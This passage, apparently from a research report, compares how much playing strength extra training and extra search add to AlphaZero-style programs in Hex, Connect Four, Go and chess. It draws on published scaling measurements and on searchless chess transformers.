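The Hex exponent is Neumann and Gros's estimate from Jones's data, and it agrees with his fitted slope of 510 points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), a paper on agents built from language models, provides a useful baseline of exactly 400 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, which is the gain for an agent that simply makes more independent attempts. Jones's toy game of drawing random numbers gives the same figure. Training improves play faster than this baseline in Hex, but only a little over half as fast as the baseline in Connect Four and Pentago.

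Neumann and Gros did not know why Hex was so different. They suggested that the cause might be the type of game, or that Jones increased the depth of his networks along with their width. Tuning could also explain part of the gap. Jones adapted his search and training settings to small networks, whereas Neumann and Gros deliberately kept nearly all the default settings of OpenSpiel, an open-source library of games and learning programs. They warned that tuning could change their exponents, and named the number of nodes searched as one of the most important settings. The close match between Connect Four and Pentago is therefore better evidence than the value 0.55 itself. It shows that two quite different games can have the same slope under the same method, but another method might change both slopes.

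### An exchange rate for Connect Four

The main experiment kept search at 300 nodes, so it measures the value of training but not the exchange rate between training and search. Calculating that rate also requires $b$, the number of Elo points gained from ten times the search. With a training slope $a$ of 220 points, making up for a tenfold cut in search takes $10^{b/220}$ times the training. The table gives this multiplier for several hypothetical values of $b$.

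| Elo from ten times the search | Exchange rate | Training needed to replace a tenfold cut in search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 158 | 2.8× |
| 187 | 15 | 7× |
| 352 | 4.2 | 40× |
| 425 | 3.3 | 85× |

The last row applies to Connect Four the value of search that Jones's figures imply for Hex. Making up for a tenfold cut in search would then take about 85 times the training, compared with about 7 times in Hex. But search could just as well be less valuable in Connect Four, as training is. If $b$ were 187, the exchange rate would be 15, as in Hex, even though the training slope is much flatter in Connect Four.

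The figure of 425 seems too high for Connect Four as a whole. At that rate, cutting the search from 300 nodes to one would lower playing strength by more than 1,050 points. The worst network in the experiment, which also searched 300 nodes, was nearly 1,200 points below perfect play, so search alone would make almost as much difference as the gap between the worst and best networks.

A smaller experiment in Neumann and Gros's appendix gives a rough upper limit on the training needed to replace search. It matched fully trained Connect Four networks of different sizes, with the same number of operations per move for every player. Small networks need fewer operations per node, so they could search up to a hundred times as many nodes as the largest ones. Larger networks still played better over much of the range. In the main experiment, ten times the network size was worth 0.88 × 400, or 352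 points. With equal operations, a network ten times larger searches about a tenth of the nodes, so its net gain is roughly $352 - b$, where $b$ is the number of points lost from a tenfold cut in search. Where larger networks played better, this gain was positive, so $b$ must have been below 352. Replacing a tenfold cut in search would then take at most about 40 times the training.

This limit is inferred from their curves rather than stated, and it does not hold when few nodes are left to remove. Larger networks lost their advantage at the upper end of the size range, and they lost it at a smaller size when the budget was small. In those matches the largest networks had very little search, so giving up more of it apparently weakened play more than the extra size strengthened it. Removing search may therefore do the most harm at the final step down to a raw network, which the experiment did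 not test because it excluded players with fewer than two nodes per move.

Extra training does not always reduce operations per move. In Connect Four, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.62, so a developer with ten times the training compute should use a network about four times as large. The program then saves compute per move only if its search can shrink more than about fourfold, which happens when $b$ is below 352. If this rule from small games applies to AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero, their networks were up to two orders of magnitude smaller than it recommends. Neumann and Gros note that a smaller network can be a good choice because it picks moves faster under a time limit.

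They also tested the networks' outputs without search, on Connect Four positions from games of random moves. The policy improved with network size but stayed far from that of a perfect player, and the smallest networks did worse than giving every legal move equal probability. The value output barely improved with size. Yet with 300 nodes of search, the best of these networks played almost perfectly, which suggests that search was still correcting many errors left by training. The test is weak evidence of how well the networks play without search, however, because random games contain positions that competent players rarely reach, and because it counted any winning move as wrong if it was not the fastest win.

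### Oware and checkers, where larger networks play worse

The games covered so far have smooth training curves that flatten only near perfect play. In Oware, Neumann and Gros found that strength rose with network size and then fell. Many networks were still improving when training ended, so the size exponent of 0.75 would probably have risen with longer runs. A later paper by the same researchers, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, again uses 300 nodes per move throughout and adds checkers, where strength also rose with network size and then fell. The limit of perfect play can't explain the drop in Oware, because networks trained with other settings reached higher ratings.

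The follow-up paper traces the failure to the positions that appear most often in the training data. Connect Four and Pentago start with an empty board and fill it, so the number of possible positions keeps growing during a game. In Oware and checkers, players remove pieces until few are left, and many games end in one of a fairly small set of nearly empty boards. These endings therefore rank among the most frequent positions. When Oware positions are ranked by frequency, openings fill roughly the first 160 places, and endings then make up more than 80% of positions.

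AlphaZero networks tend to learn frequent positions first. On Oware endings, the value errors of all but the largest networks rose as much as tenfold. The largest networks predicted the endings well but did worse on the openings. During training, the largest Oware network improved on early positions and then got worse at them, while its predictions for late positions kept improving.

For the trade between training and search, this is a poor use of training. Near the end of a game there are few moves to consider, and even a search without guidance from a network can find the best one. Search needs the network most in the opening, where there are too many continuations to explore. A raw network would need to know both phases, but the large networks had lost opening knowledge that search could not supply, and had used capacity on endgame knowledge that 300 nodes of search would have supplied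 anyway.

The cause of the forgetting remains uncertain. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* proposes that the correct value of an opening position keeps changing as the players improve, while the value of an endgame position hardly changes, and that these repeated changes leave some neurons permanently inactive. Neumann and Gros had earlier blamed their program's board encoding, because Oware's input consists of seed counts rather than zeros and ones. In another toy game with non-binary inputs, large networks trained properly once a new network had to beat the current self-play network before replacing it. Either way, the failure depends partly on the training method, so it doesn't prove that Oware or checkers sets a fundamental limit. Still, a developer can't assume that a larger training budget will replace search just because smaller budgets did.

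No 2025 or 2026 study found so far varies both training and search in a board game, so Hex remains the only game with a measured exchange rate. In 2026, Braun rated a finished chess network with several amounts of search, which shows only the value of search. Braun had also considered tuning the chess program on 7×7 and 9×9 Go boards, where experiments take less compute. In exploratory games, the first player had a strong advantage, games were short, and the network quickly learned to predict the winner. He concluded that settings tuned there were unlikely to carry over to chess. Exchange rates measured on small boards may not carry over either.

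## How much strength search adds to a fixed network in Go and chess

Most measurements in Go and chess use one finished network and vary only how much it searches. They give $b$, the Elo gain from ten times the search, but not $a$, the gain from ten times the training, which is also needed to calculate how much extra training would make up for a loss of search. The answer depends heavily on $a$. If ten times the search is worth 500 Elo points, replacing it takes about ten times the training at the slope measured in Hex, but nearly 190 times at the slope measured in Connect Four.

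The measurements show how much strength a program loses without search, and whether each tenfold increase in search adds the same amount. In Hex, a tenfold increase adds about 425 points, though this figure is only calculated from Jones's other figures. In Go, the gains are mostly larger. In chess, they start at about 425 points and shrink to a third of that as the search grows.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

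The best-known comparison comes from a tournament among DeepMind's own Go programs. Silver and colleagues entered the final AlphaGo Zero network both with and without tree search. The network had 40 residual blocks (small stacks of convolutional layers) and had trained for about 40 days on 29 million games of self-play. It reached 5,185 Elo with search, using five seconds per move on a machine with four TPUs, and 3,055 without search.

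This gap, like the widest ones in Hex, is too large to measure with a direct match. The estimate depends on results against programs in between, mainly three earlier versions of AlphaGo rated 3,144, 3,739 and 4,858. Silver and colleagues also included AlphaGo's matches against the human professionals Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, because ratings based only on games between programs would have been unrealistically high. The estimate is still less reliable between the upper two of the earlier versions, which are 1,119 points apart. At that distance, the weaker side wins about one game in 630.

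The paper gives no node count for the tournament. In self-play, a search of 1,600 simulations took about 0.4 seconds, which would make 20,000 in five seconds. If that speed belongs to the 20-block network of an earlier run, the larger network may have searched only about 10,000. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), a paper on attacks against Go programs, reports that AlphaZero later searched about 16,000 nodes per second in its matches, which would make 80,000 in five seconds. This uncertainty has a limited effect on the value of a tenfold step, which depends only on the logarithm of the node count. Spreading 2,130 points over the range from one node to 10,000 gives 533 points per tenfold step, and extending the range to 80,000 gives 434.

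The raw network was only 89 Elo points weaker than AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over 176 GPUs. The raw network would score about 37% against it. Two years of progress had therefore made up for nearly all of the older program's search, but longer training was only part of the reason. When Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games, switching to residual blocks added over 600 Elo to the program's rating with search, and merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

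### What each step of search adds in Go

An appendix to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* gives more detailed figures for KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu that volunteers now train on their own computers. It plots the ratings of several KataGo networks against nodes per move and reproduces AlphaZero ratings from Schmid and colleagues (2021). *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) reports measurements for Facebook's open reimplementation of AlphaZero, trained on 2,000 GPUs. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

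| Program | Nodes per move | Elo gained | Elo per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, later network | 1 to 8 | 325 | 360 |
| KataGo, later network | 8 to 512 | 1,437 | 796 |
| KataGo, earlier network | 1,600 to 80,000 | 834 | 491 |
| AlphaZero | 800 to 16,000 | 1,040 | 799 |
| ELF OpenGo | each doubling from 800 to 25,600 | about 200 | about 660 |

The figure for the earlier KataGo network comes from extending a straight line beyond the measurements, so it is less certain than the figures in the two rows above it.

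Up to eight nodes, KataGo gains less than half as much strength per doubling of nodes as it does over the next few hundred. This is probably because the search formula spends most of the first passes on the move the policy already prefers, and eight passes seldom find enough evidence to change that choice. A line fitted to ratings at hundreds of nodes and extended down to a single node would therefore underestimate the raw network and overstate how much strength a ban on search would remove. At KataGo's rate between 8 and 512 nodes, the raw network would be about 2,160 points weaker than the program with 512 nodes, but the actual gap is 1,762 points.

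The appendix also reports that the curves for different KataGo networks have similar shapes and differ mainly in height, so a given increase in search adds about as many points to a weak network as to a strong one. Villalobos and Atkinson had to assume this for Hex when they added up separate contributions from training and search, and it seems to hold for Go over the range tested. However, the assumption was most doubtful near perfect play, and all these players are far from that level.

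*Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) combined three older networks, trained on human games, with a search of 1,000 rollouts per move. The searching programs won far more often than the raw networks, but the improvement was smaller for stronger networks. By contrast, search does not become less useful as KataGo's network gets stronger, possibly because training improves the value estimates along with the policy, and search depends on both.

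### Doubling the search in ELF OpenGo

Tian and colleagues let their final network play against itself, giving one side twice as many rollouts (their word for nodes). As White, the side with more search won 80–90% of the games, an advantage of 250–400 Elo. As Black, it won only 55–75%, an advantage of 35–200 Elo that shrank almost to nothing as both searches grew. Tian and colleagues took this to mean that the network had reached a ceiling when it played Black.

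Another possible explanation for Black's apparent ceiling is komi, the 7.5 extra points White receives because Black moves first. If komi favours White between equal players, White's results overstate the value of doubling the search and Black's understate it. Averaging the Elo differences for the two colours cancels this bias. The average is between 225 and 300 points at the low end of the range, where Black did best, and between 125 and 200 at the high end, where Black gained almost nothing. If this explanation is right, doubling the search adds less strength as the search grows but still adds a lot at 25,600 nodes, and much of Black's apparent ceiling comes from White's growing advantage.

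Tian and colleagues point out a further problem with matches between two copies of one network. The copy that searches more examines every line its opponent examines, plus others, so it can exploit mistakes that a different program might not make. They repeated the experiment with their final network against an earlier prototype and still found a gain of about 200 points per doubling. But the prototype had a similar design, so the repetition only partly removes the bias.

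Extra search can help a network play ladders in Go. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board with forced moves, and the outcome can depend on a single stone at the far end. Human beginners learn to read ladders early because each move is obvious, but ELF OpenGo learned them slowly and still misplayed some at the end of training. On a set of 100 ladder positions, raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 rollouts generally reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them.

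### Opponents that change the value of search

All these ratings come from games against ordinary opponents, mostly programs of the same family. Search can be worth far more against an unusual opponent. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a program trained solely to beat KataGo's latest network while that network played without search. The program won by luring KataGo into passing too early. After making its last move, the raw network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, but it lost almost every time, including all 160 games of one test. A version of the attack that took KataGo's search into account won 88% of games when KataGo searched 8 nodes per move, but only 8% when it searched 16.

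By ordinary ratings, searching 16 nodes adds perhaps 550 Elo points to the raw network. Against this adversary, the same search turned certain defeat into a score of about 92%, a gain of well over 1,000 points. An opponent that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games when the raw network had Black, but it stopped being a threat once KataGo searched four nodes. Search does not protect KataGo completely, because a second adversary in the same study eventually learned to beat it when it searched 4,096 nodes. Still, developers who remove search and restore the lost Elo through training could be left with a program that plays as well as before against familiar opponents but much worse against unfamiliar ones.

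Ratings that link programs to humans are even less reliable. The same appendix gives three estimates of the human-scale rating of AlphaZero with 800 nodes, each from a different comparison with weaker programs. The estimates are 3,174, 3,419 and 3,813, which range from the world's top 300 to nearly the level of the best player. The gains in the table are more reliable because most come from comparing a program with itself or related programs at different amounts of search.

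### Diminishing returns in chess engines

Chess programmers studied the value of search long before neural networks became dominant. Around 1980, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess machine Belle that differed only in search depth against one another. The results led to a rule of thumb that each extra ply (one move by one side) adds about 250 rating points, and each doubling of speed adds about 100. Together, these figures imply that searching one ply deeper takes between five and six times as much work. A gain of 100 points per doubling equals 332 points per tenfold increase in speed.

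Modern engines don't follow such a constant rule. Meloni (2021), in *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, ran more than 110,000 games with the engine Stockfish 13, at limits from one node to 256 million nodes per move. He set the ratings on a human scale by using an older engine whose strength was established by a long-running rating list. According to values Braun later read off the curve, Stockfish 13's rating rises from 1,700 at 1,000 nodes to 2,470 at 10,000 and 3,100 at 100,000, gains of 770 and 630 points.

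Above that, the curve flattens. Braun puts its upper end about 400 points above his own program, or roughly 3,650. Stockfish is rated 3,230 at 200,000 nodes, so each tenfold increase from there to 256 million nodes would add only about 135 points. Meloni played just a few hundred games at the largest setting, so the last part of the curve is uncertain, but he considered the trend clear.

He also tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The raw network rated above 2,200, strong enough to challenge a human master. With 100 nodes it reached about 3,000, and beyond 10,000 nodes its rating barely rose. In an informal test of an earlier Leela network, Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, found that each doubling above 400,000 nodes added only 1 to 7 points. A forum post is weak evidence for the exact number, but the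 result matches Meloni's finding that Leela eventually gains little from more search.

Stockfish 13 could evaluate positions with either a small neural network called NNUE or an older handcrafted formula, which let Meloni compare learned knowledge with search inside one engine. Below about 800 nodes per move, the network brought no advantage. At very large node counts, Stockfish with NNUE matched the handcrafted version while searching a sixteenth as many nodes. The difference between the two versions at 64 million nodes was about 100 Elo. A factor of 16 is four doublings, so each doubling at that depth was worth only about 25 Elo. Learned knowledge can replace a large factor of search there largely because further doublings add so little strength.

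### Braun's chess network at five levels of search

The most complete recent measurement with a single network uses Meloni's Stockfish ratings. Braun trained a chess network with 6.32 million parameters for 2.5 days on eight consumer graphics cards, then tested it without search and with searches of up to 100,000 nodes per move. The opponents were copies of Stockfish 13, each limited to a fixed number of nodes and assigned the rating for that limit on Meloni's curve. Each match had 100 games, from 50 openings played once with each colour. Braun played two matches at each level of search and took the rating from the match whose score was closer to 50%.

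| Nodes per move | Rating | 95% interval | Gain over the row above | Draws in 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw network | 1,658 | 1,608–1,710 | – | 24 |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400–2,512 | 798 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875–2,977 | 469 | 48 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065–3,163 | 189 | 44 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206–3,297 | 137 | 56 |

The first gain covers two tenfold steps, so it averages 399 points per step. The total for those two steps is almost exactly what Leela gained over the same range in Meloni's test. Over all five steps, search added 1,593 points, an average of 319 per tenfold increase. That average is close to the old rule from Belle, but it is a poor guide to any single step. It is about a third lower than the gain from 100 to 1,000 nodes and more than twice the gain from 10,000 to 100,000.

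If the errors of the separate matches are independent, each of the last three gains has a margin of about 70 to 75 points either way. The drop from 469 to 189 is too large to be chance, but the drop from 189 to 137 could be chance. Matches against shared opponents suggest that the last two gains were about the same size. The programs with 1,000 and 10,000 nodes scored 45% and 65% against the copy of Stockfish limited to 50,000 nodes, a gain of 143 points that doesn't depend on Stockfish's rating. The programs with 10,000 and 100,000 nodes both played the copy limited to 100,000 nodes, and the gain was 133 points.

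### A stretched yardstick

At each level of search, the rating based on games against the stronger Stockfish opponent is higher than the rating based on games against the weaker one. The difference is 128 points at 100 nodes, 102 at 1,000, 46 at 10,000 and 4 at 100,000. Braun lists drawn games, calibration errors, peculiarities of the match-up and chance as possible causes, but his matches can't separate them.

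The direction of the error fits the problem that Tian and colleagues raised about testing against related engines. On Meloni's scale, Stockfish is 250 points stronger with 10,000 nodes than with 5,000. Braun's program scored 48% against the 10,000-node setting and 65% against the 5,000-node setting, which puts them only about 120 points apart. Meloni had rated many of the settings by having Stockfish play against itself, and a deeper search may beat a shallower copy of the same engine more often than its strength against unrelated engines would suggest. If so, the gaps in the lower part of the scale are too large, and so are Braun's gains there.

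His results allow a rough correction. The program with 100 nodes was 14 points below the Stockfish limited to 10,000 nodes, and the program with 1,000 nodes was 123 points above the one limited to 20,000. The gain from 100 to 1,000 nodes is therefore 137 points plus the true distance between those two opponents. Meloni's scale makes that distance 230, which gives a gain of 367. If the true distance is half as large, as the matches suggest for the neighbouring pair, the gain is about 250. The same reasoning lowers the gain of 100 nodes over the raw network from 798 points to between 450 and 610.

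Another of Braun's experiments supports the lower values. He had a frozen network play the same opponent with different amounts of search, and its score rose from 31.8% at 200 nodes to 53.7% at 400 and 74.8% at 1,600. Over the middle and upper part of this range, he fitted a gain of 81 Elo points per doubling, or 269 per tenfold increase. The gain from extra search in chess still shrinks as the search grows, but probably by a factor of about two between the first thousand nodes and the last step, rather than the factor of more than three in the table.

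### How draws shrink the gains

Part of the remaining decline comes from draws. Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72. Its score of 64% corresponds to an Elo lead of only 100 points. Because it lost no games, it could have scored higher only by drawing fewer. In Go, where komi normally rules out draws, a program that never lost would have an Elo lead too large to measure.

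Draws become more common in Braun's matches as the programs get stronger, rising from about a fifth of the games at 100 nodes to more than half at 100,000. The wins and losses show that search was still correcting many mistakes. Against Stockfish limited to 50,000 nodes, the program won 21 games and lost 31 with 1,000 nodes, then won 45 and lost 15 with 10,000. Excluding draws, this tenfold increase would be worth about 260 points instead of 143. The next tenfold increase, measured the same way against the stronger opponent, would be worth about 240 instead of 133.

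These larger numbers show how much a gain in Elo depends on how often games are drawn, but they shouldn't be treated as the true values, because a draw is a real result and often a good one. A 140-point step in chess can reflect as large an improvement in the moves as a considerably larger step in Go. An exchange rate that takes $b$ from chess and $a$ from a game without draws is therefore meaningless.

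### Limits in nodes and limits in seconds

Braun limited his program by nodes, whereas the AlphaGo Zero tournament limited thinking time. Faster hardware lets a program with a node limit finish sooner but doesn't make it stronger. Under a time limit, faster hardware or software lets the program search more nodes, so the measured value of search partly reflects the engineers' skill. The choice of limit can also change which of two programs looks better. NNUE leads by about 100 Elo at equal node counts, but Meloni estimates a lead of 50–60 Elo at equal time, because the handcrafted formula is about twice as fast.

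KataGo beat ELF OpenGo in all three of their 400-game matches on a single graphics card, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper that introduced KataGo. The matches covered small and large searches and included both fixed node counts and fixed time per move.

Nodes aren't all equally useful, either. To search faster, a program can explore several lines at once, but then it chooses each line before it has the results of the others. In Braun's tests at 1,000 nodes, exploring 16 lines at once made the match about eleven times faster and lowered the estimated rating by 45 points, a difference within the margin of error. At 100 nodes, it lowered the rating by about 235 points. *Useful data*, a page of the Stockfish project's wiki, reports a comparable loss. To play equally well, Stockfish needs about twice as many nodes with 64 processor threads as with one, even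 with a budget of hundreds of millions of nodes per game.

Braun explored one line at a time up to 1,000 nodes, four at 10,000 and sixteen at 100,000, so the last two gains on his curve combine the benefit of more search with a small loss from searching less carefully. The loss shrinks as the total search grows, so correcting for it would probably add a few tens of points at most.

### What is known of the training side

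Braun's run gives limited evidence about the effect of more training. Late in the run, he rated the program 28 times over 9.2 hours of further training, using 64 nodes per move. The first 14 ratings averaged 2,374 and the last 14 averaged 2,377. He expects more training of the same kind to add tens of points rather than hundreds. Removing search would lower the program's rating by almost 1,600 points at its strongest and by about 800 for a version limited to 100 nodes. Nine hours is a short extension of a 60-hour run, so the plateau doesn't show what ten times the training would do. Braun thinks larger gains would require changes to the method, such as a larger network, deeper search during self-play or more varied training data.

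The KataGo appendix comes closer to comparing training with search, because it includes two networks with different amounts of training. The earlier network is about as strong as the best one in the original KataGo paper. It had learned from about 400 million positions, judging by its file name, and the later network from about 2.9 billion. In a direct match, the earlier network with 1,600 nodes was 823 points stronger than the later network without search. Based on the ratings at 8 and 512 nodes, the later network would need roughly 40 nodes to match the earlier one at 1,600.

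Cutting 1,600 nodes to 40 reduces the node count fortyfold. If the networks have the 15 and 40 blocks that their file names indicate, the later one needs 4.7 times as many operations per node, so operations per move fall by a factor of only about 8.5. The training data grew by a factor of 7.2, and training compute must have grown by more, because KataGo's developers moved to larger networks and deeper searches during self-play. If compute had grown only as fast as the data, the exchange rate would be about 12. Faster growth in compute would make it lower.

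The upper limit of 12 is a little below Jones's figure of 15 for Hex. It combines an interpolated node count with ratings gathered for another purpose, and the training methods changed between the two networks, so it can't replace a proper measurement. It covers only the reduction from 1,600 nodes to about 40. The extra training did not make up for removing search entirely. With more than seven times the training data and a larger network, the later KataGo playing without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the earlier one.

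## Networks trained to play without search: how much of the gap training has closed

KataGo's networks are designed to guide a search. A developer who could not use search would instead train a network from the start to play without it, as several groups have done in chess. The search measurements do not determine $a$, the Elo gain from ten times the training, but these groups' results provide evidence about it.

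In the largest experiment of this kind, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how closely a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, can imitate the chess engine Stockfish 16 without searching (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024).

### Fifteen billion moves valued by Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions. Stockfish then spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. They released the resulting 15.3 billion examples, each with a position, a move and a win percentage, as ChessBench. Producing the dataset would have taken a single processor 8,864 days.

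The transformers learned to predict which of 128 equal ranges the win percentage fell in. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the move with the highest predicted value. The three networks had 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. Each trained for 10 million steps of 4,096 examples, or about 2.7 passes through the data.

The paper doesn't report total training compute, but the usual rule for transformers, six operations per parameter per input symbol, gives an estimate. With 79 symbols per example, training the largest network took about 5.2 × 10²¹ operations and training the smallest took about 1.8 × 10²⁰. The larger figure is about 50,000 times the limit Jones set for his longest Hex runs.

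Ruoss and colleagues then held a tournament with 400 games between each pair of players. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, each in three forms: the raw network, the value output applied to every legal move, and the network with a normal search of 400 nodes.

| Player | Raw network | Best value among legal moves | 400 nodes of search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
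| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Transformer, 9 million | – | 2,025 | – |
| Transformer, 136 million | – | 2,259 | – |
| Transformer, 270 million | – | 2,299 | – |

The largest transformer finished more than 500 Elo points above AlphaZero's raw network, but 171 below AlphaZero with search and 559 below Leela with search. Stockfish, which produced the transformer's training labels, reached 2,711 when playing with the same 50 milliseconds per move it had used for labeling. The transformer was 412 points weaker, giving it an expected score of under 9% against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether larger networks would close this gap or whether it needs a different design.

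The gap almost disappears on chess puzzles. The transformer solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles and AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%, even though AlphaZero was clearly the stronger player. A later experiment confirms that puzzle scores are a poor substitute for ratings. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes several ways of training a searchless chess network further through self-play. The version with the best puzzle score solved 94.9%, about one percentage point more than the original network, but played no better.

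### What size, data and labels contributed

Increasing the network's size from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 Elo points. Doubling it from there added another 40, give or take about 20. In smaller tests, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks of 400,000 to 34 million parameters on different amounts of data. With only 10,000 games, networks of 7 million parameters or more began to overfit, learning the training positions at the expense of new ones. With 100,000 games, they no longer did. A larger network therefore helps only if there is enough data to train it.

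They also trained three versions of the 9-million-parameter network on labels from one million games. The first learned the value of every legal move, the second learned the value of each position, and the third learned only which move Stockfish ranked highest. The first was 235 points stronger than the second and 492 points stronger than the third. Much of this advantage came from the number of examples, because a million games contain 1.6 billion legal moves but only 55 million positions. When all three versions had 40 million examples, the first two were level, and about 250 to 265 points stronger than the third. Having about thirty times as many labelled examples therefore made the move-value network around 240 points stronger.

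Training on labels from a longer Stockfish search did not help a network of this size. When Stockfish's time rose from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds per move, the network's puzzle score went from 84.0% to 83.3%. A larger network might make better use of the more careful labels. The choice of positions mattered far more. In the main setup, each position appeared in the training set once, however often people had reached it. When the researchers restored the natural frequencies, which favour common opening moves, the puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

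The small transformer also did badly in unfamiliar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back row before the game, its Lichess rating was 1,539, compared with 2,054 in ordinary chess. The ratings come from different sets of games, so the difference is imprecise, but a drop of about 500 points suggests that much of what the network had learned was specific to ordinary chess.

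### Whether comparing every legal move is a search

One objection is that a program that evaluates every legal move before choosing is already searching one move ahead. That description fits Leela and AlphaZero. Lc0 (2024), a post by the Leela project, explains that in the value test the program makes each legal move in turn, evaluates the resulting position, and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

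The case that the DeepMind transformers play without search is stronger. The network receives the current position and a move, but not the resulting position, so it has to predict the move's effect itself. Choosing the highest of thirty predicted values is then similar to choosing the highest of thirty policy probabilities. But a policy network produces all its probabilities in one evaluation, while the transformer needs a separate evaluation for each move. This report therefore does not count the transformer as playing as a raw network, whether or not the procedure is called a search.

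The extra evaluations use a lot of arithmetic. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) puts the 270-million-parameter transformer at 427 billion operations per move, assuming only 20 legal moves. With 30, which is closer to the average that Ruoss and colleagues give, it would use 640 billion. AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters. Even if it applies all of them at each of the 64 squares, 400 evaluations take about 700 billion operations, counted the same way. The transformer therefore used nearly as much arithmetic per move without a search tree as AlphaZero did with one, and was 171 points weaker.

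On the same type of chip, the transformer took 57 milliseconds per move and AlphaZero took 293. This is probably because a program can evaluate thirty independent moves at once, whereas each step of a tree search depends on earlier results.

Four networks played better when they used their value output to compare every legal move than when they chose moves with their policy output. The gain was 126 points for Leela and 215 for AlphaZero in the DeepMind tournament, and Monroe and colleagues measured gains of 72 and 92 for two other Leela networks. A rating based on the value output should therefore be lowered by roughly 100 to 200 points before it is compared with the rating of a network that uses only its policy output.

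The transformer's play also includes a small amount of real search. The network cannot tell a quick win from a slow one when both have predicted values near 100%, so it sometimes played aimlessly in won positions. When its five best moves all scored above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's choice among them. This helped only in games that were already won, but some of those games might otherwise have ended in draws.

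### Grandmaster strength against people

The largest transformer in the experiment earned a Lichess blitz rating of 2,895 in 174 games against people. Ruoss and colleagues describe this as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the site, the network earned a rating of only 2,299.

Critics argued online that blitz makes a network without search look stronger than it is. People have only a few minutes for the whole game and play worse than they would in a tournament, while the network picks each move in a fraction of a second and would gain nothing from more time. The critics asked for games against strong players at tournament speed. One of the lead researchers replied that the network had already beaten some grandmasters, but that legal obstacles and the number of games needed made such results hard to publish. The paper limits its grandmaster claim to play against humans.

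Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the 600-point difference. People resign lost positions, whereas programs play on and benefit when the network fails to finish the game. People and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. And programs may exploit tactical mistakes that people miss. Strong human players who reviewed the games found that most of the losses to programs came from a single tactical blunder in the game, a kind of mistake that search is good at catching. Ratings earned against people therefore understate how much a program would lose by not searching when its opponents do.

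### Leela's raw networks

Other critics pointed out that DeepMind had not produced the strongest searchless player. Volunteers on the Leela project (Lc0) had been improving their networks for years. In the project's test on 1,000 hard puzzles, rated 2,200 to 2,800, its newest network, BT4, solved more with a single evaluation per move than the DeepMind transformer did by comparing every move. Ruoss and colleagues accept the point in the later version of their paper. They add that Leela explicitly aims for strong play with little computation, while they wanted to test how well a standard transformer can imitate a search.

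Lc0's *Transformer Progress* (2024) lists the raw-policy ratings of successive networks, measured from T78, the project's strongest convolutional network.

| Network | Date | Parameters (millions) | Operations per evaluation (billions) | Raw-network Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T78 | December 2021 | 194.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| BT1 | August 2022 | 92 | 5.6 | +13 |
| BT2 | March 2023 | 82 | 4.0 | +123 |
| BT3 | October 2023 | 105.5 | 4.2 | +179 |
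| BT4 | February 2024 | 191.3 | 7.6 | +270 |

Most of the improvement came from better design. Between T78 and BT3, the raw network gained 179 points while the computation per evaluation fell by two thirds. The largest single change let the network relate squares by how pieces move, so that it treats two corners joined by a bishop's diagonal as close together. Only the step from BT3 to BT4 was mainly an increase in network size.

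Ruoss and colleagues describe T82, the Leela network they tested in the DeepMind tournament, as convolutional, with 15 blocks and 768 filters. But the table lists BT3 as a transformer with 15 layers and a width of 768, so they may have tested a transformer of that type instead. If so, that transformer matched the rating of their own largest network with one evaluation per move and about a hundredth of the operations.

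The strongest published raw rating on the DeepMind scale belongs to Leela-CF, a 2026 network with 191 million parameters and nearly the same design as BT4. Monroe and colleagues trained it on games that an earlier Leela network had played with 600 nodes of search per move. They then held a new tournament with DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer fixed at its old rating of 2,299. Leela-CF scored 2,374 as a raw network and 2,466 when it compared the values of all legal moves. The raw network was about 75 points above DeepMind's transformer, with a margin of error of roughly 50, and used one fifty-sixth of the operations per move. It trained for 6 million steps. If each step used 2,048 positions, as in the paper's smaller runs, training took about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, not counting those used to generate the games. That is roughly a tenth of the estimate for the largest DeepMind transformer.

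By these ratings, networks playing without search have almost caught up with an older program that searches, but remain far behind a recent one. Searching 400 nodes raised AlphaZero's rating from 1,777 to 2,470. Leela-CF reaches 2,374 without search, which closes 86% of that gap, and it draws level when it compares all legal moves. But search has also improved, because better networks guide it. In the DeepMind tournament, Leela searching 400 nodes was rated 2,858, nearly 500 points above the best raw network.

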